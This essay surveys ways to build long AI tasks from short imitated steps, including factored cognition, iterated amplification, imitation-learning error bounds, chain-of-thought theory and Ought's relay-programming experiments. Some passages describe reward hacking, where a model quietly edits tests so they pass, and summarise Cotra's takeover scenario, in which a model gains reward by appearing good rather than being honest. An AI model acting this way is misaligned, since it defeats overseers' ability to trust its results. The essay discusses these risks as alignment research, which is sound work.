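# Composing short imitated steps into long tasks through decomposition and scaffolding

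## Short imitated steps as an alternative to training on outcomes

Language models learn mostly by imitation. Developers train a neural network to predict each next word in a very large body of text that people wrote. The network can then write a paragraph, fix a bug or answer an exam question about as well as many of those people. These tasks take a person minutes, but a lot of valuable work takes weeks or years. Developers have two broad ways to make the system do longer work. They can leave the imitating model as it is and combine many short pieces of its work, or they can train it further on whether the whole long task succeeded. Researchers have argued since the mid-2010s about whether the first way can match the second. The answer affects how capable AI systems become and how well people can check what those systems do.

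### One job, several kinds of training

A programmer might take about a week to make an online shop accept a second currency. She reads the billing code, finds and changes every place that assumes a single currency, writes and runs tests, and spends a day fixing a rounding error she introduced two days earlier. The length of a task is its horizon, which researchers measure either in dependent steps or in the time a skilled person would need.

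Imitation training on this job means giving a model records of what programmers wrote or did and adjusting it to predict the next word or action. The training doesn't depend on whether the shop eventually charges anyone the right amount. A base model is a language model trained only in this way, on text.

Most chat models have also had preference training. The model writes two versions of a reply, such as a function that converts prices, and a person picks the better one. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward, then makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. People rate single replies without waiting to see how the whole job turns out, so preference training doesn't reward success on long tasks.

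In outcome training, the model attempts the whole job, perhaps over several hundred commands, and the reward depends on the final result, such as whether a set of tests passes. Over many attempts, training makes the choices in successful runs more likely, including choices that no programmer would have made. It can therefore find methods that nobody has recorded, some of which may be unwanted.

Developers can also use step supervision, in which a person or another model checks each step, such as the change to the rounding code. Training or checking then relies on those verdicts instead of Friday's result.

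### Why short steps might be enough

One argument for composing short steps is that they provide far more training examples than long tasks do. A person who works 2,000 hours a year produces 12,000 ten-minute stretches of work a year, or 120,000 in ten years, but only one example of ten years' work. A model that needs thousands of examples can learn the short stretches by imitation but has almost nothing from which to learn the ten-year one. Training on outcomes faces the same shortage at that length, since a ten-year task yields one reward per decade.

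Ought, a non-profit research organisation, based its programme on this scarcity of outcome data. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), part of an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun in favour of supervising process instead of outcomes, lists multi-decade forecasts, policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research as work for which outcome data is hard or impossible to gather. Data on what keeps a viewer watching the next video is easy to gather by comparison. If someone could break the long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, people could supply demonstrations of the short ones.

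The argument is much weaker for the currency job, because a test suite runs in minutes and a developer can restart the job as often as the budget allows. Outcome training is easy to run on programming tasks like this, so composed imitation faces its strongest competition there.

Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller tasks that people or models can solve separately and then recombine. The three main ways to compose short imitated steps into long tasks differ in how much information is available at each step.

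Factored cognition is the strictest of these approaches. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it as solving hard problems through small contributions from agents who mostly lack context and do not know the big picture. In the currency job, one model call might get a single function and the question "does this assume dollars?", with no information about the shop. In Ought's worked example, a person wants to know whether iron supplements would help. The procedure clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each paper's subjects resemble this person, whether it reports a randomised trial, and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. It discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. If none pass, it loosens the question and searches again. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the word "recipe" for a program that lays out such a breakdown. A designer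 can write the recipe in advance, or the system can produce it during the work, because deciding how to split a task is also a short task that can be imitated.

Chain of thought removes the isolation between steps. The model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each new sentence can draw on everything it has already written. For example, the model can note on the first line that prices are stored as whole cents and use that fact forty lines later.

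A scaffold is the program around a model that splits tasks, calls tools, keeps notes and decides what the model sees next. For the currency job, it might show the model a to-do list and the latest test output, run whatever command the model writes, and repeat until the tests pass or the money runs out. The routes can be freely combined. For example, a scaffold can send isolated questions to separate model calls, as in factored cognition, and the model can write a chain of thought in each call.

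All of them depend on the per-step success rate, the probability that a model gets one step right given that the earlier steps were right. They also depend on whether correct short steps add up to the whole job, which is harder to measure. By Thursday the programmer understands the billing code better than she did on Monday, and some of what she knows isn't in her notes. A series of workers who each spent ten minutes on the job would have only the notes. Ought later ran experiments with people to find out how much this limitation hurts the work.

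### Humans Consulting HCH, and iterated amplification

Ought introduces the idea with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. You probably couldn't answer one about spontaneously broken supersymmetry unless you already knew the physics. Ought then supposes that during those 15 minutes you can give up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes of subjective time, and you get its answer immediately. In the last step, each copy has 100 assistants too.

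If you have 100 assistants and each of them has 100 more, that makes 10,101 workers, including you. At 15 minutes each, they work about 2,525 hours in total, which is more than a working year. Adding another level of assistants at the same ratio raises the total to 126 working years. The dispute is over whether a year of labour split into 15-minute pieces can accomplish what one person does in a year.

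Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the idea to its limit in January 2016. In his thought experiment, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore ask a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

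Nobody can run HCH, since it needs perfect imitation and unlimited copies, but it is useful as a definition of what composed imitation would deliver if nothing went wrong. Christiano also defined versions that someone could build. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learner produces the answer a person would rate most highly after consulting that same learner. Christiano thought that neither could be more capable than the learning algorithm inside it, and did not know whether either could match it. He suspected that the reward-maximising version probably could and that the predicting version, which only imitates, probably could not.

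A tree of copies is also ruinously expensive, because every level multiplies the work. Iterated amplification is Christiano's way around the cost. It relies on distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another model or of a larger system. *Supervising strong learners* (2018), which also tries the method on small algorithmic problems, uses H for a human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the group that consists of H and several copies of X. In its simplest form the cycle goes like this:

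1. Train a first model, X₀, to imitate H on small tasks.
2. Let H tackle somewhat larger tasks by delegating pieces to copies of X₀.
3. Train a new model, X₁, to reproduce the group's answers directly, without the delegation.
4. Put copies of X₁ in the place of X₀ and repeat.

In symbols, Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify^H(Xₙ)). If H has k helpers at each round and distillation loses nothing, then Xₙ answers as a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ people would, but with only one model call. With 100 helpers and three rounds, the tree has 1,010,101 people, but each training example takes at most one person and 100 calls.

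OpenAI's plain-language account of the method emphasizes the source of the training signal. At the start, nobody has answers to the large tasks. People break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the current model can handle, and the combined solutions become training data for the next model. Repeating this extends the training signal to larger and larger tasks. OpenAI compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used its network to search ahead and then trained the network to predict what the search had found, but notes that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, since the rules of Go determine who won. There is no such rule for judging an answer about vaccine policy produced by a person and 100 helpers, so the next model will learn to imitate that answer whether or not it is good.

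The construction can fail in at least two places, delegation and distillation. Delegation assumes that people above some threshold of general ability can work through any problem that a more capable system could solve, given enough helpers, memory and time. That may be true of long division but not of the insight a mathematician has after five years in one field. Distillation can fail because the mistakes of X₁ go into the group that teaches X₂. It also makes the reasoning harder to inspect. A person can read a tree of questions and answers node by node, but X₁ gives only the answer at the root, without the steps that made it trustworthy.

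### Process and outcome

Readability matters because the people who developed these ideas mostly wanted safety. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, which rely on task breakdowns that people can understand and direct supervision of the reasoning steps, from outcome-based systems, which rely on end-to-end optimisation and supervision of final results. For example, engineers trusted the process behind the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, although they had no record of similar telescopes unfolding well.

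In the currency job, a model rewarded when the tests pass earns the same reward for correct billing code as for a quiet edit that makes the tests pass whatever the code does. Ought raises the same concern about much more capable systems. People cannot write down everything they want from a long task, so they reward a proxy that captures whether things seem good. Sufficiently strong optimisation will eventually raise the proxy by the easiest means, which may be tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people instead train each component on how well it fills a role they understand, the training creates no pressure to game a final score.

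A modular design does not guarantee any of this. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how the position will change, and one that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Training optimises all three together for reward, and the second need not describe anything a person would recognise as the game. Similarly, if outcome training jointly shapes a scaffold's "planner" and "reviewer", or the steps in a tidy chain of thought, their apparent roles are weak evidence of what they actually do. Many real systems fall between imitating steps and training on outcomes. Ought puts WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, in this group because it keeps the stages of a human search but learns its queries from how highly people rate the final answer.

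Ought calls this benefit "safety by construction", which seems too strong. A supervisor can approve each of a thousand steps and still miss their combined effect, just as a program made of thousands of simple lines can hide a serious bug. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a failure in a process-based system can be traced to a step.

Ought's essay concedes that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric. A team starts with a sensible breakdown of the task, then adjusts the parts to raise an overall score, and soon nobody can interpret the parts separately. This happened in computer vision and language processing, where the older structured systems perform much worse than the ones that replaced them. Ought placed its hopes in tasks that have no usable score, and in making process-based systems good enough that there is little temptation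 to optimise end to end. In 2022 it thought either approach could still prevail.

### The expectation that outcome training wins

Others already expected training on outcomes to win out. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that wants a model, Alex, to do the remote work of a scientist. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate what a person would do next at a computer, perhaps from screen captures and keystrokes logged on Magma employees' laptops, until it roughly does the sorts of things people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks, rewarding Alex for solving olympiad problems quickly, for writing efficient code without bugs, or for giving business advice that sounds promising and works when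 people follow it. Cotra calls this approach "human feedback on diverse tasks".

In Cotra's scenario, imitation is only the first stage of training. She assumes that the company, Magma, would not stop at a model that imitates what a human would do, because it wants systems that reach ambitious goals in ways people cannot anticipate. The training techniques already existed in 2022. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, the StarCraft program AlphaStar started with imitation before reinforcement learning, and instruction-following models had learned from human ratings. The remaining step was to apply these techniques to harder and more varied tasks at a larger scale.

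Cotra says that her essay assumes, without defending it, that the recipe scales far enough, and that her scenario is simplified. She also assumes that companies race and take only basic precautions. She concludes that an AI takeover is then more likely than not, because a model that understood its own training well enough would earn more reward by looking good than by being honest. She lists advanced forms of iterated amplification among strategies that might be safer, but says there is no strong evidence that they are feasible. Her argument is therefore a prediction about what companies will find easiest, and it leaves open whether composed imitation could work.

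*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, comes closer to arguing that. In the essay, a tool AI only computes answers, which people then review and act on, while an agent AI acts on its own and learns by reinforcement. The economic half of the essay applies Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the pace, so firms will want to remove the overseer.

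The other half is about intelligence and bears more directly on imitation. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of how to recover from them, and a model trained on those records behaves strangely outside routine situations. Long sequences make this worse because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. A collection of random robot-arm movements, for example, would probably contain no successful grip. A learner has to try its best candidate, see what happens and try a better one. Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict human moves and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, in positions that no human game in its data contained.

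There is also a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do whatever a tool does. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is pointless. Even then, the proof doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, which matters most in choosing between composing short steps and training on outcomes.

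Gwern's target is also slightly different from composed imitation, because a scaffold around a base model does act. It runs commands, reads the errors and tries again. Gwern also says that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after training only on text prediction, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The point about coverage still applies to composed imitation. A long task takes a model into situations that its human examples do not contain, and imitation alone gives it no obvious way to find out what works there.

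### What a fair comparison needs

These arguments are theoretical, and they are hard to test because both systems have to start from the same model. Comparing a scaffold built on last year's base model with this year's outcome-trained model would mostly measure a year of general progress.

Compute has to be comparable as well, and the two routes use it at different times. A scaffold that makes 1,000 model calls per job needs no training compute, but it uses a lot of compute every time it runs. Outcome training uses most of its compute up front, and that compute can be spread over millions of jobs. Which route uses less in total therefore depends on the number of jobs, so a careful experiment reports both training and run-time compute. The crudest way to use more compute at run time is to make many attempts. Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one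 of k attempts solves. A high pass@k shows that the model can sometimes produce a solution, but this helps a user only if something, such as a reliable test suite, can identify the successful attempt.

Both systems also need the same tools. A scaffold that runs the shop's tests and retries after a failure still counts as composition, because it uses information about outcomes to steer one job without changing the model's weights. The model trained on outcomes should therefore be able to run the tests too. Less obviously, a designer who tries fifty scaffolds and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has done a little outcome optimisation by hand.

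The model inside the scaffold must have had no outcome training, and experiments break this condition more often than any other. A base model meets the condition, and so does one with added preference training. A model distilled from an outcome-trained model does not, even if it was trained only by imitation, because the behaviour it copied was learned from rewards on finished tasks.

Many of the scaffolds that researchers have tested since late 2024 run on outcome-trained models. These tests can show that a scaffold improves such a model's performance. But if one of these systems finishes the currency job, the final score is not enough to tell whether the scaffold made the difference or the model had learned during its training to keep a long job on track.

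## Theory of errors and learning over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, a job that needs all n steps to be right succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 10-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step job 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. The currency job might take 300 commands. At 99% per command, only 5% of attempts would get through it without a mistake.

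Small improvements in p greatly increase the length of job a model can complete. The job length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), or 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. These two models would be hard to tell apart on a few hundred single-step questions, but the first finishes the 300-command job 5% of the time and the second 74%.

The formula pⁿ can hold even when errors aren't independent, although people often say it assumes independence. If p is the chance of getting a step right given that the earlier steps were right, multiplying those chances always gives the probability of a flawless run. But p must still be the same at every step and in every job, and a single mistake must ruin the job.

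Jobs differ in difficulty. Suppose the per-step success rate is 99.9% in half of them and 98.1% in the other half. The average is still 99%, but 53% of 100-step jobs succeed instead of 37%, and 37% of 300-step jobs succeed instead of 5%, because most of the easy jobs still succeed. So a success rate that falls more slowly with length than pⁿ predicts is, on its own, weak evidence that the model repairs its mistakes.

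### Mistakes that someone catches

Repair has a large effect when it happens. If the shop's tests catch nine mistakes in ten, and the model fixes those before moving on, damaging mistakes remain in only 0.1% of steps, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time. Repair takes less work when the model finds the mistake early. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, with a 99% chance of success on each. If the model noticed every error at once and redid only that step, it would need about 1,010 step attempts to finish. If it had to go back to the beginning after each error, it would need about 2.3 million. Taking a vote among several attempts at each step, as some puzzle experiments do, can also catch errors early.

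All of this depends on the work and the check failing for different reasons. If a model writes both the billing code and its test on the wrong assumption that the shop stores prices in whole dollars, the test will pass. If one mistake in ten is of a kind the checks can't catch, running more checks won't raise the 100-step job's success rate above 90%.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An uncaught mistake can also spoil the steps that follow. Suppose a model reads 100 binary digits and notes after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It works out each note from the previous note and the new digit, with a 99% chance of handling each step correctly. One slip makes every later note wrong until a second slip cancels it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula of Kääriäinen's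 that gives about 29 wrong notes in 100 for this example. A test that supplied the correct previous note each time would find only about one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound for imitation training on an expert's records, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. If ε is the probability that the learner departs from the expert in situations the *expert* gets into, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, then over T steps the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and after it the learner may be in a situation the records don't cover, where it can go wrong at every remaining step. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the possible excess loss, until the learner reaches the maximum loss at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation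 Learning* (2020) describes the cause as an "inability to get back on track". The bound is a worst case that some problems reach, but many stay far below it.

Ross and colleagues showed the effect in two video games. In the first, they trained a program to steer a kart on a track floating in space, using laps driven by a person. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and showed little about how to recover from a bad position. In the second, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well back. The learner therefore had no examples of how to get free when it ended up pressed against an obstacle, and it stayed there.

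Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), keeps the expert involved:

1. Train the learner on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. The guarantee also improves, to extra damage of about uTε, where u is the most damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the damage grows in proportion to T. If the learner can delete the only copy of the billing records, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears. Because ε is measured in the situations the learner gets into, the guarantee is useful only if the learner can imitate the expert well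 there too.

DAgger partly addresses Gwern's objection that expert records contain few recoveries. It collects the missing examples without rewarding a finished task, and each example is a short piece of work. This is difficult in practice because, for the currency job, a programmer would have to look at thousands of half-broken versions of the shop's code and write down what she would do next in each.

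### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound was long a standard argument against plain imitation on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the growth comes from how the older analysis counts errors, which takes the average error per step and scales it up with the length of the task. The paper instead uses the probability that the learner differs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until the first difference, both have been in the same situations, so it doesn't matter which of them was acting. A run with no difference loses nothing, and a run with at least one loses at most R, the largest total reward the task can earn.

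For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's expected shortfall is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of different policies the learner could represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. Suppose a correct billing system is worth 1 and anything else 0, so R is 1, and the logarithm is 50. Then 4,000 recorded jobs bring the model's success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether a job takes 50 steps or 500. This is consistent with pⁿ, where n instead counts steps, because either the error per step is very small or the mistakes cluster in the same few runs.

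The result requires a learner that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and train with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for next-word prediction. The total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer. The table shows how the number of recorded runs needed for a fixed shortfall grows with the horizon H when some of these conditions change.

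| Expert and learner | One reward for the whole job | A reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, same parameters at every step | No growth | H |
| Consistent expert, separate parameters for each step | H | H² |
| Expert who varies, same parameters at every step | No growth | H² in the worst case |

Human experts do not always act the same way in the same situation, which slows learning even where task length has no effect on it. Halving the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can take four times as many demonstrations from an inconsistent expert, compared with twice as many from a consistent one.

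The assumption that the learner can represent the expert is harder to accept, because a model that is given only the programmer's notes and code cannot exactly reproduce choices that depend on what she remembers. Foster and colleagues show that dependence on the horizon can return when the match is imperfect, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

Their own experiments show the same sensitivity. They trained imitators of a simulated walker and of an Atari player at horizons from 50 to 500, and the imitators did no worse at longer horizons. They then trained a small language model to imitate another that closes nested brackets in the right order, and the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to the expert network, which has to be more complicated to close longer sequences. Walking for 500 steps repeats the same activity. The currency job is closer to the bracket task, because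 what is right at step 400 depends on what the programmer opened at step 12.

The n runs in the theorem are full-length runs. The theorem shows that imitating complete 500-step jobs need not be harder than imitating complete 50-step jobs, but it gives no guarantee for a model that has seen only ten-minute fragments. This limits the theorem's use for composing short pieces, because the case for composition rests on having many fragments and very few whole jobs.

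Foster and colleagues also construct cases in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length. In one two-step task, the expert's first move is very complicated, but any first move is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only records of the expert has to imitate the complicated move, while one that can consult the expert can ignore it and learn the correction. In another case, being told how much each action worsens the result helps a great deal, but only a learner that tries its own actions can use this information. Outcome training also gives the model feedback on its own actions.

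### An error curve fitted to real models

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured how the accuracy of the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 falls with task length. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, multiplying and moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They report that a formula of the form pⁿ fits the data badly.

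Their alternative starts from the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its attention mechanism determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that these weights are always slightly wrong and that the errors add up over the text. The model still writes the correct token until the total error passes a threshold. They derive the accuracy a on a task of length c as

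a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate per token, q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. If q is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The next table sets r so that this curve agrees with 99% per step at length 100.

| Length | pⁿ with p = 99% | Accumulating error, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
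| 25 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% |
| 400 | 2% | 3% |

Splitting a task into shorter calls helps under only one of the two curves. Under pⁿ, a 100-step task has a 37% chance of success. Splitting it into four 25-step calls doesn't change that, because each call has a 78% chance and all four must succeed. If errors accumulate over the text and each call starts with clean text, the same split raises success from 37% to 99.7%, provided nothing is lost between calls. In that case, much of the benefit would come from keeping the text short, however well the subtasks were chosen.

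The formula fitted almost every combination of task and model, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model uses different methods for different lengths, and the formula fitted again when their prompt prescribed one method. The fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism, because a version in which errors add up more slowly fitted about as well. The tasks are also narrow, since each has one correct output and repeats a simple operation on digits or similar symbols. All three models had outcome training, so the curve may not carry over to a base model. Failure rates fitted to agents doing real work are separate evidence.

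A practical test in the same paper supports the idea that irrelevant tokens distract models. Flash multiplied more accurately when the prompt told it to mark each digit's place with a power of x. With those labels, it did better than the stronger Pro model did with a plain prompt.

### What written steps let a transformer compute

Besides adding chances for error, written steps can change which problems a transformer can solve at all. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token, however long the question is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers that answer immediately place them within TC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Most theorists believe that this class excludes some simple sequential tasks, such as tracking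 the order of five cups while someone repeatedly swaps them.

When the model writes a token and reads it back, the result of one pass becomes input to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for an input of length n. If the number of written steps grows only like the logarithm of n, the gain is slight, and they found no concrete problem where it helps. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, so it can solve the cups problem. If it can be any polynomial in n, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

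The construction gets its power from chaining many short steps, each a small lookup. Each written token records one move of a Turing machine, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the current position, then finds the last token that wrote there to determine what is on the tape. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps let a model with few layers solve sequential problems that would otherwise need ever more layers.

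Merrill and Sabharwal make assumptions that favour the transformer. They assume that attention averages exactly over the tokens it selects, slightly change the standard design, and let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Most importantly, they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

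Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. The proof relies on the widely believed conjecture that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. But a transformer of constant size can reach the answer by writing out the usual steps, using five layers for arithmetic and four for equations.

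They then trained small models on a million examples of each task at each level of difficulty. Three-layer models that learned from worked solutions were almost perfect, while models of up to five layers that learned only from answers mostly stayed below 60%. Solutions to five-variable equations were roughly 500 tokens long, so getting even 99% of them entirely right requires a per-token success rate of about 99.998%. Imitation can therefore reach the per-step accuracy needed to keep pⁿ high, at least on a clean task with plentiful examples. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on those with 16 to 18, slightly beyond the lengths in its examples.

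### The parity problem

A model may be unable to learn a solution even if it can represent it. The standard example is parity. Four positions in a string of eight binary digits are secretly chosen, say 2, 3, 6 and 8, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. For the string 10110101, the four digits are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is odd. The learner sees many strings with their answers and has to work out which positions count.

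Answers alone provide almost no useful signal for the usual training methods. Suppose the learner guesses positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and three of the four are correct. Across all possible strings, that guess gives the right answer exactly half the time, the same as a guess with no correct positions. Training a neural network relies on small changes that each improve it slightly, but here nothing improves until the whole guess is right. The number of possible guesses grows from only 70 with eight digits to about 2.4 × 10³⁷ with 128 digits, of which 64 count.

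Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, add worked steps. The solution first gives the parity of positions 2 and 3, which is odd for this string, then the parity of positions 6 and 8, which is even, and combines them to get odd. The learner can now find the first pair by itself, because 128 digits form only 8,128 pairs, and the correct pair matches the first step every time while the others match it half the time. Each later step combines two results already on the page, so the learner solves 63 easy problems instead of searching through 10³⁷ possibilities.

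Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, can learn parity this way in a number of training updates that grows polynomially with the number of digits. They extend the result to every problem in P, as long as the training data contains enough intermediate results and each one depends on only a few earlier ones. They also show, under standard cryptographic or complexity assumptions, that some of these problems can't be learned efficiently from the final answers alone.

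The network is trained to predict each step from the correct earlier steps, but at test time it has to rely on its own. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. For 63 steps and a final error of 1%, an error rate of about 0.016% per step is enough. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to its square as in Ross and Bagnell's result, because a wrong final answer counts only once however many steps went wrong.

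In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Eran Malach (2023) shows that even a linear next-token predictor, one of the simplest kinds, can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if its training data contains suitable chains of thought. He proposes measuring a problem's difficulty by the number of intermediate tokens it requires.

### Scores for steps and scores for outcomes

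*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie, 2025) seems more favorable to training on final results for long problems than the results above. It compares a learner that receives a score for every step of each recorded attempt with one that receives only the total. It proves that the second learner needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the horizon, provided the attempts have good coverage, meaning that they include, often enough, the situations and actions that a good policy would go through.

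The parity problem shows why the two sets of results are compatible. Jia and colleagues count the data a learner needs but not the computation needed to use it. Each answer in the 128-digit problem rules out about half the remaining candidates, so somewhat more than 124 answers usually identify the 64 positions. If the answers contain no errors, a program can find the positions quickly by solving linear equations. Ordinary neural network training can't find them, even though the answers contain enough information.

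A score rates a step the model took itself, while a worked step shows the model a correct one. A model that never writes a useful step on a hard problem learns little from scores, whether they cover each step or only the final result. The theorem's coverage condition excludes that situation. So the theorem weakens the case for paying people to grade each step, but has less bearing on the value of worked examples to imitate. The polynomial factor could also be large in practice. Even a factor of H, the number of steps, would mean 500 times as much data for a 500-step job.

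Jia and colleagues' second result shows how to score steps from outcomes, without anyone reading the steps. If a developer can restart the model from any point and check the final answers, a step's score is the change it makes to the chance of success. For example, if 40% of attempts succeed when the model continues from just before a step, and 70% succeed when it continues from just after, the step's score is 0.3.

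### Where the worked steps come from

Every positive result about learning from worked steps assumes that someone supplies the steps. In the parity problem, only someone who already knows the hidden positions can write the intermediate results. Feng and colleagues could produce a million worked solutions because the procedure for solving linear equations has been known for centuries. They leave open how a model could learn such solutions from only a few examples, or from answers alone.

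Human records only partly fill the gap. The shop's repository contains the finished currency code, but probably not the two designs the programmer abandoned on Tuesday or her reasons for abandoning them. Iterated amplification could produce new steps, but only for questions that a person knows how to split.

The model can also write the steps it is trained on. A developer samples many attempts at each problem, keeps those that end in a correct answer, and trains the model to imitate them. Each update looks like ordinary imitation, but the method is a simple form of outcome training because the developer chooses which attempts to keep by their final answers.

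## Experiments with people working in short shifts

Iterated amplification starts from a model that imitates a person doing a small piece of work, so researchers can test the idea with people before building the model. If competent programmers can't solve a problem in ten-minute contributions, a model trained to imitate those contributions will probably struggle too. The model might still succeed, because it can read ten pages of notes in seconds and a developer can run a thousand identical copies of it.

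### Programming in relay

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed a game called relay programming. The first player works on a hard problem for ten minutes, then passes notes and code to a second player who has never seen the problem. Shlegeris expected the slowdown to depend on the task. Building the front end of an app might take less than twice as long, since the next job is usually obvious. Translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French might be impossible in ten-minute pieces, no matter how many people took a turn.

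Ought ran the game from September to November 2018 with problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, each player had ten minutes, a shared document for notes and a code editor. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

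The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought's progress report from the time gives slightly different totals, with 98 users and 281 turns. Those turns average about seven, or 70 minutes, per problem. Many chains therefore stopped before they had used much more time than a single programmer might need. Dividing the 48 hours by the four solutions gives 12 hours per solution, eight times the longest estimate for a programmer working alone, but this figure includes the time spent on abandoned chains.

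Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient on these problems. Some of the volunteers could not have solved the problems alone either, so it is hard to tell whether the ten-minute limit caused the failures.

In the chain working on a problem called Prize Strings, the players built on each other's work and had the answer after three turns. On another problem, the players' answer after 13 turns was wrong by only 0.00000001. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. One line of its program set the entry for a number's first digit to "False" in the record of digits used, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. It was hard to find in a ten-minute turn because a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly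 large program.

Reading took up much of the players' time. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began using square brackets and strikethrough to mark what the next person could skip. On one problem, they spent several turns tidying the document and listing next steps.

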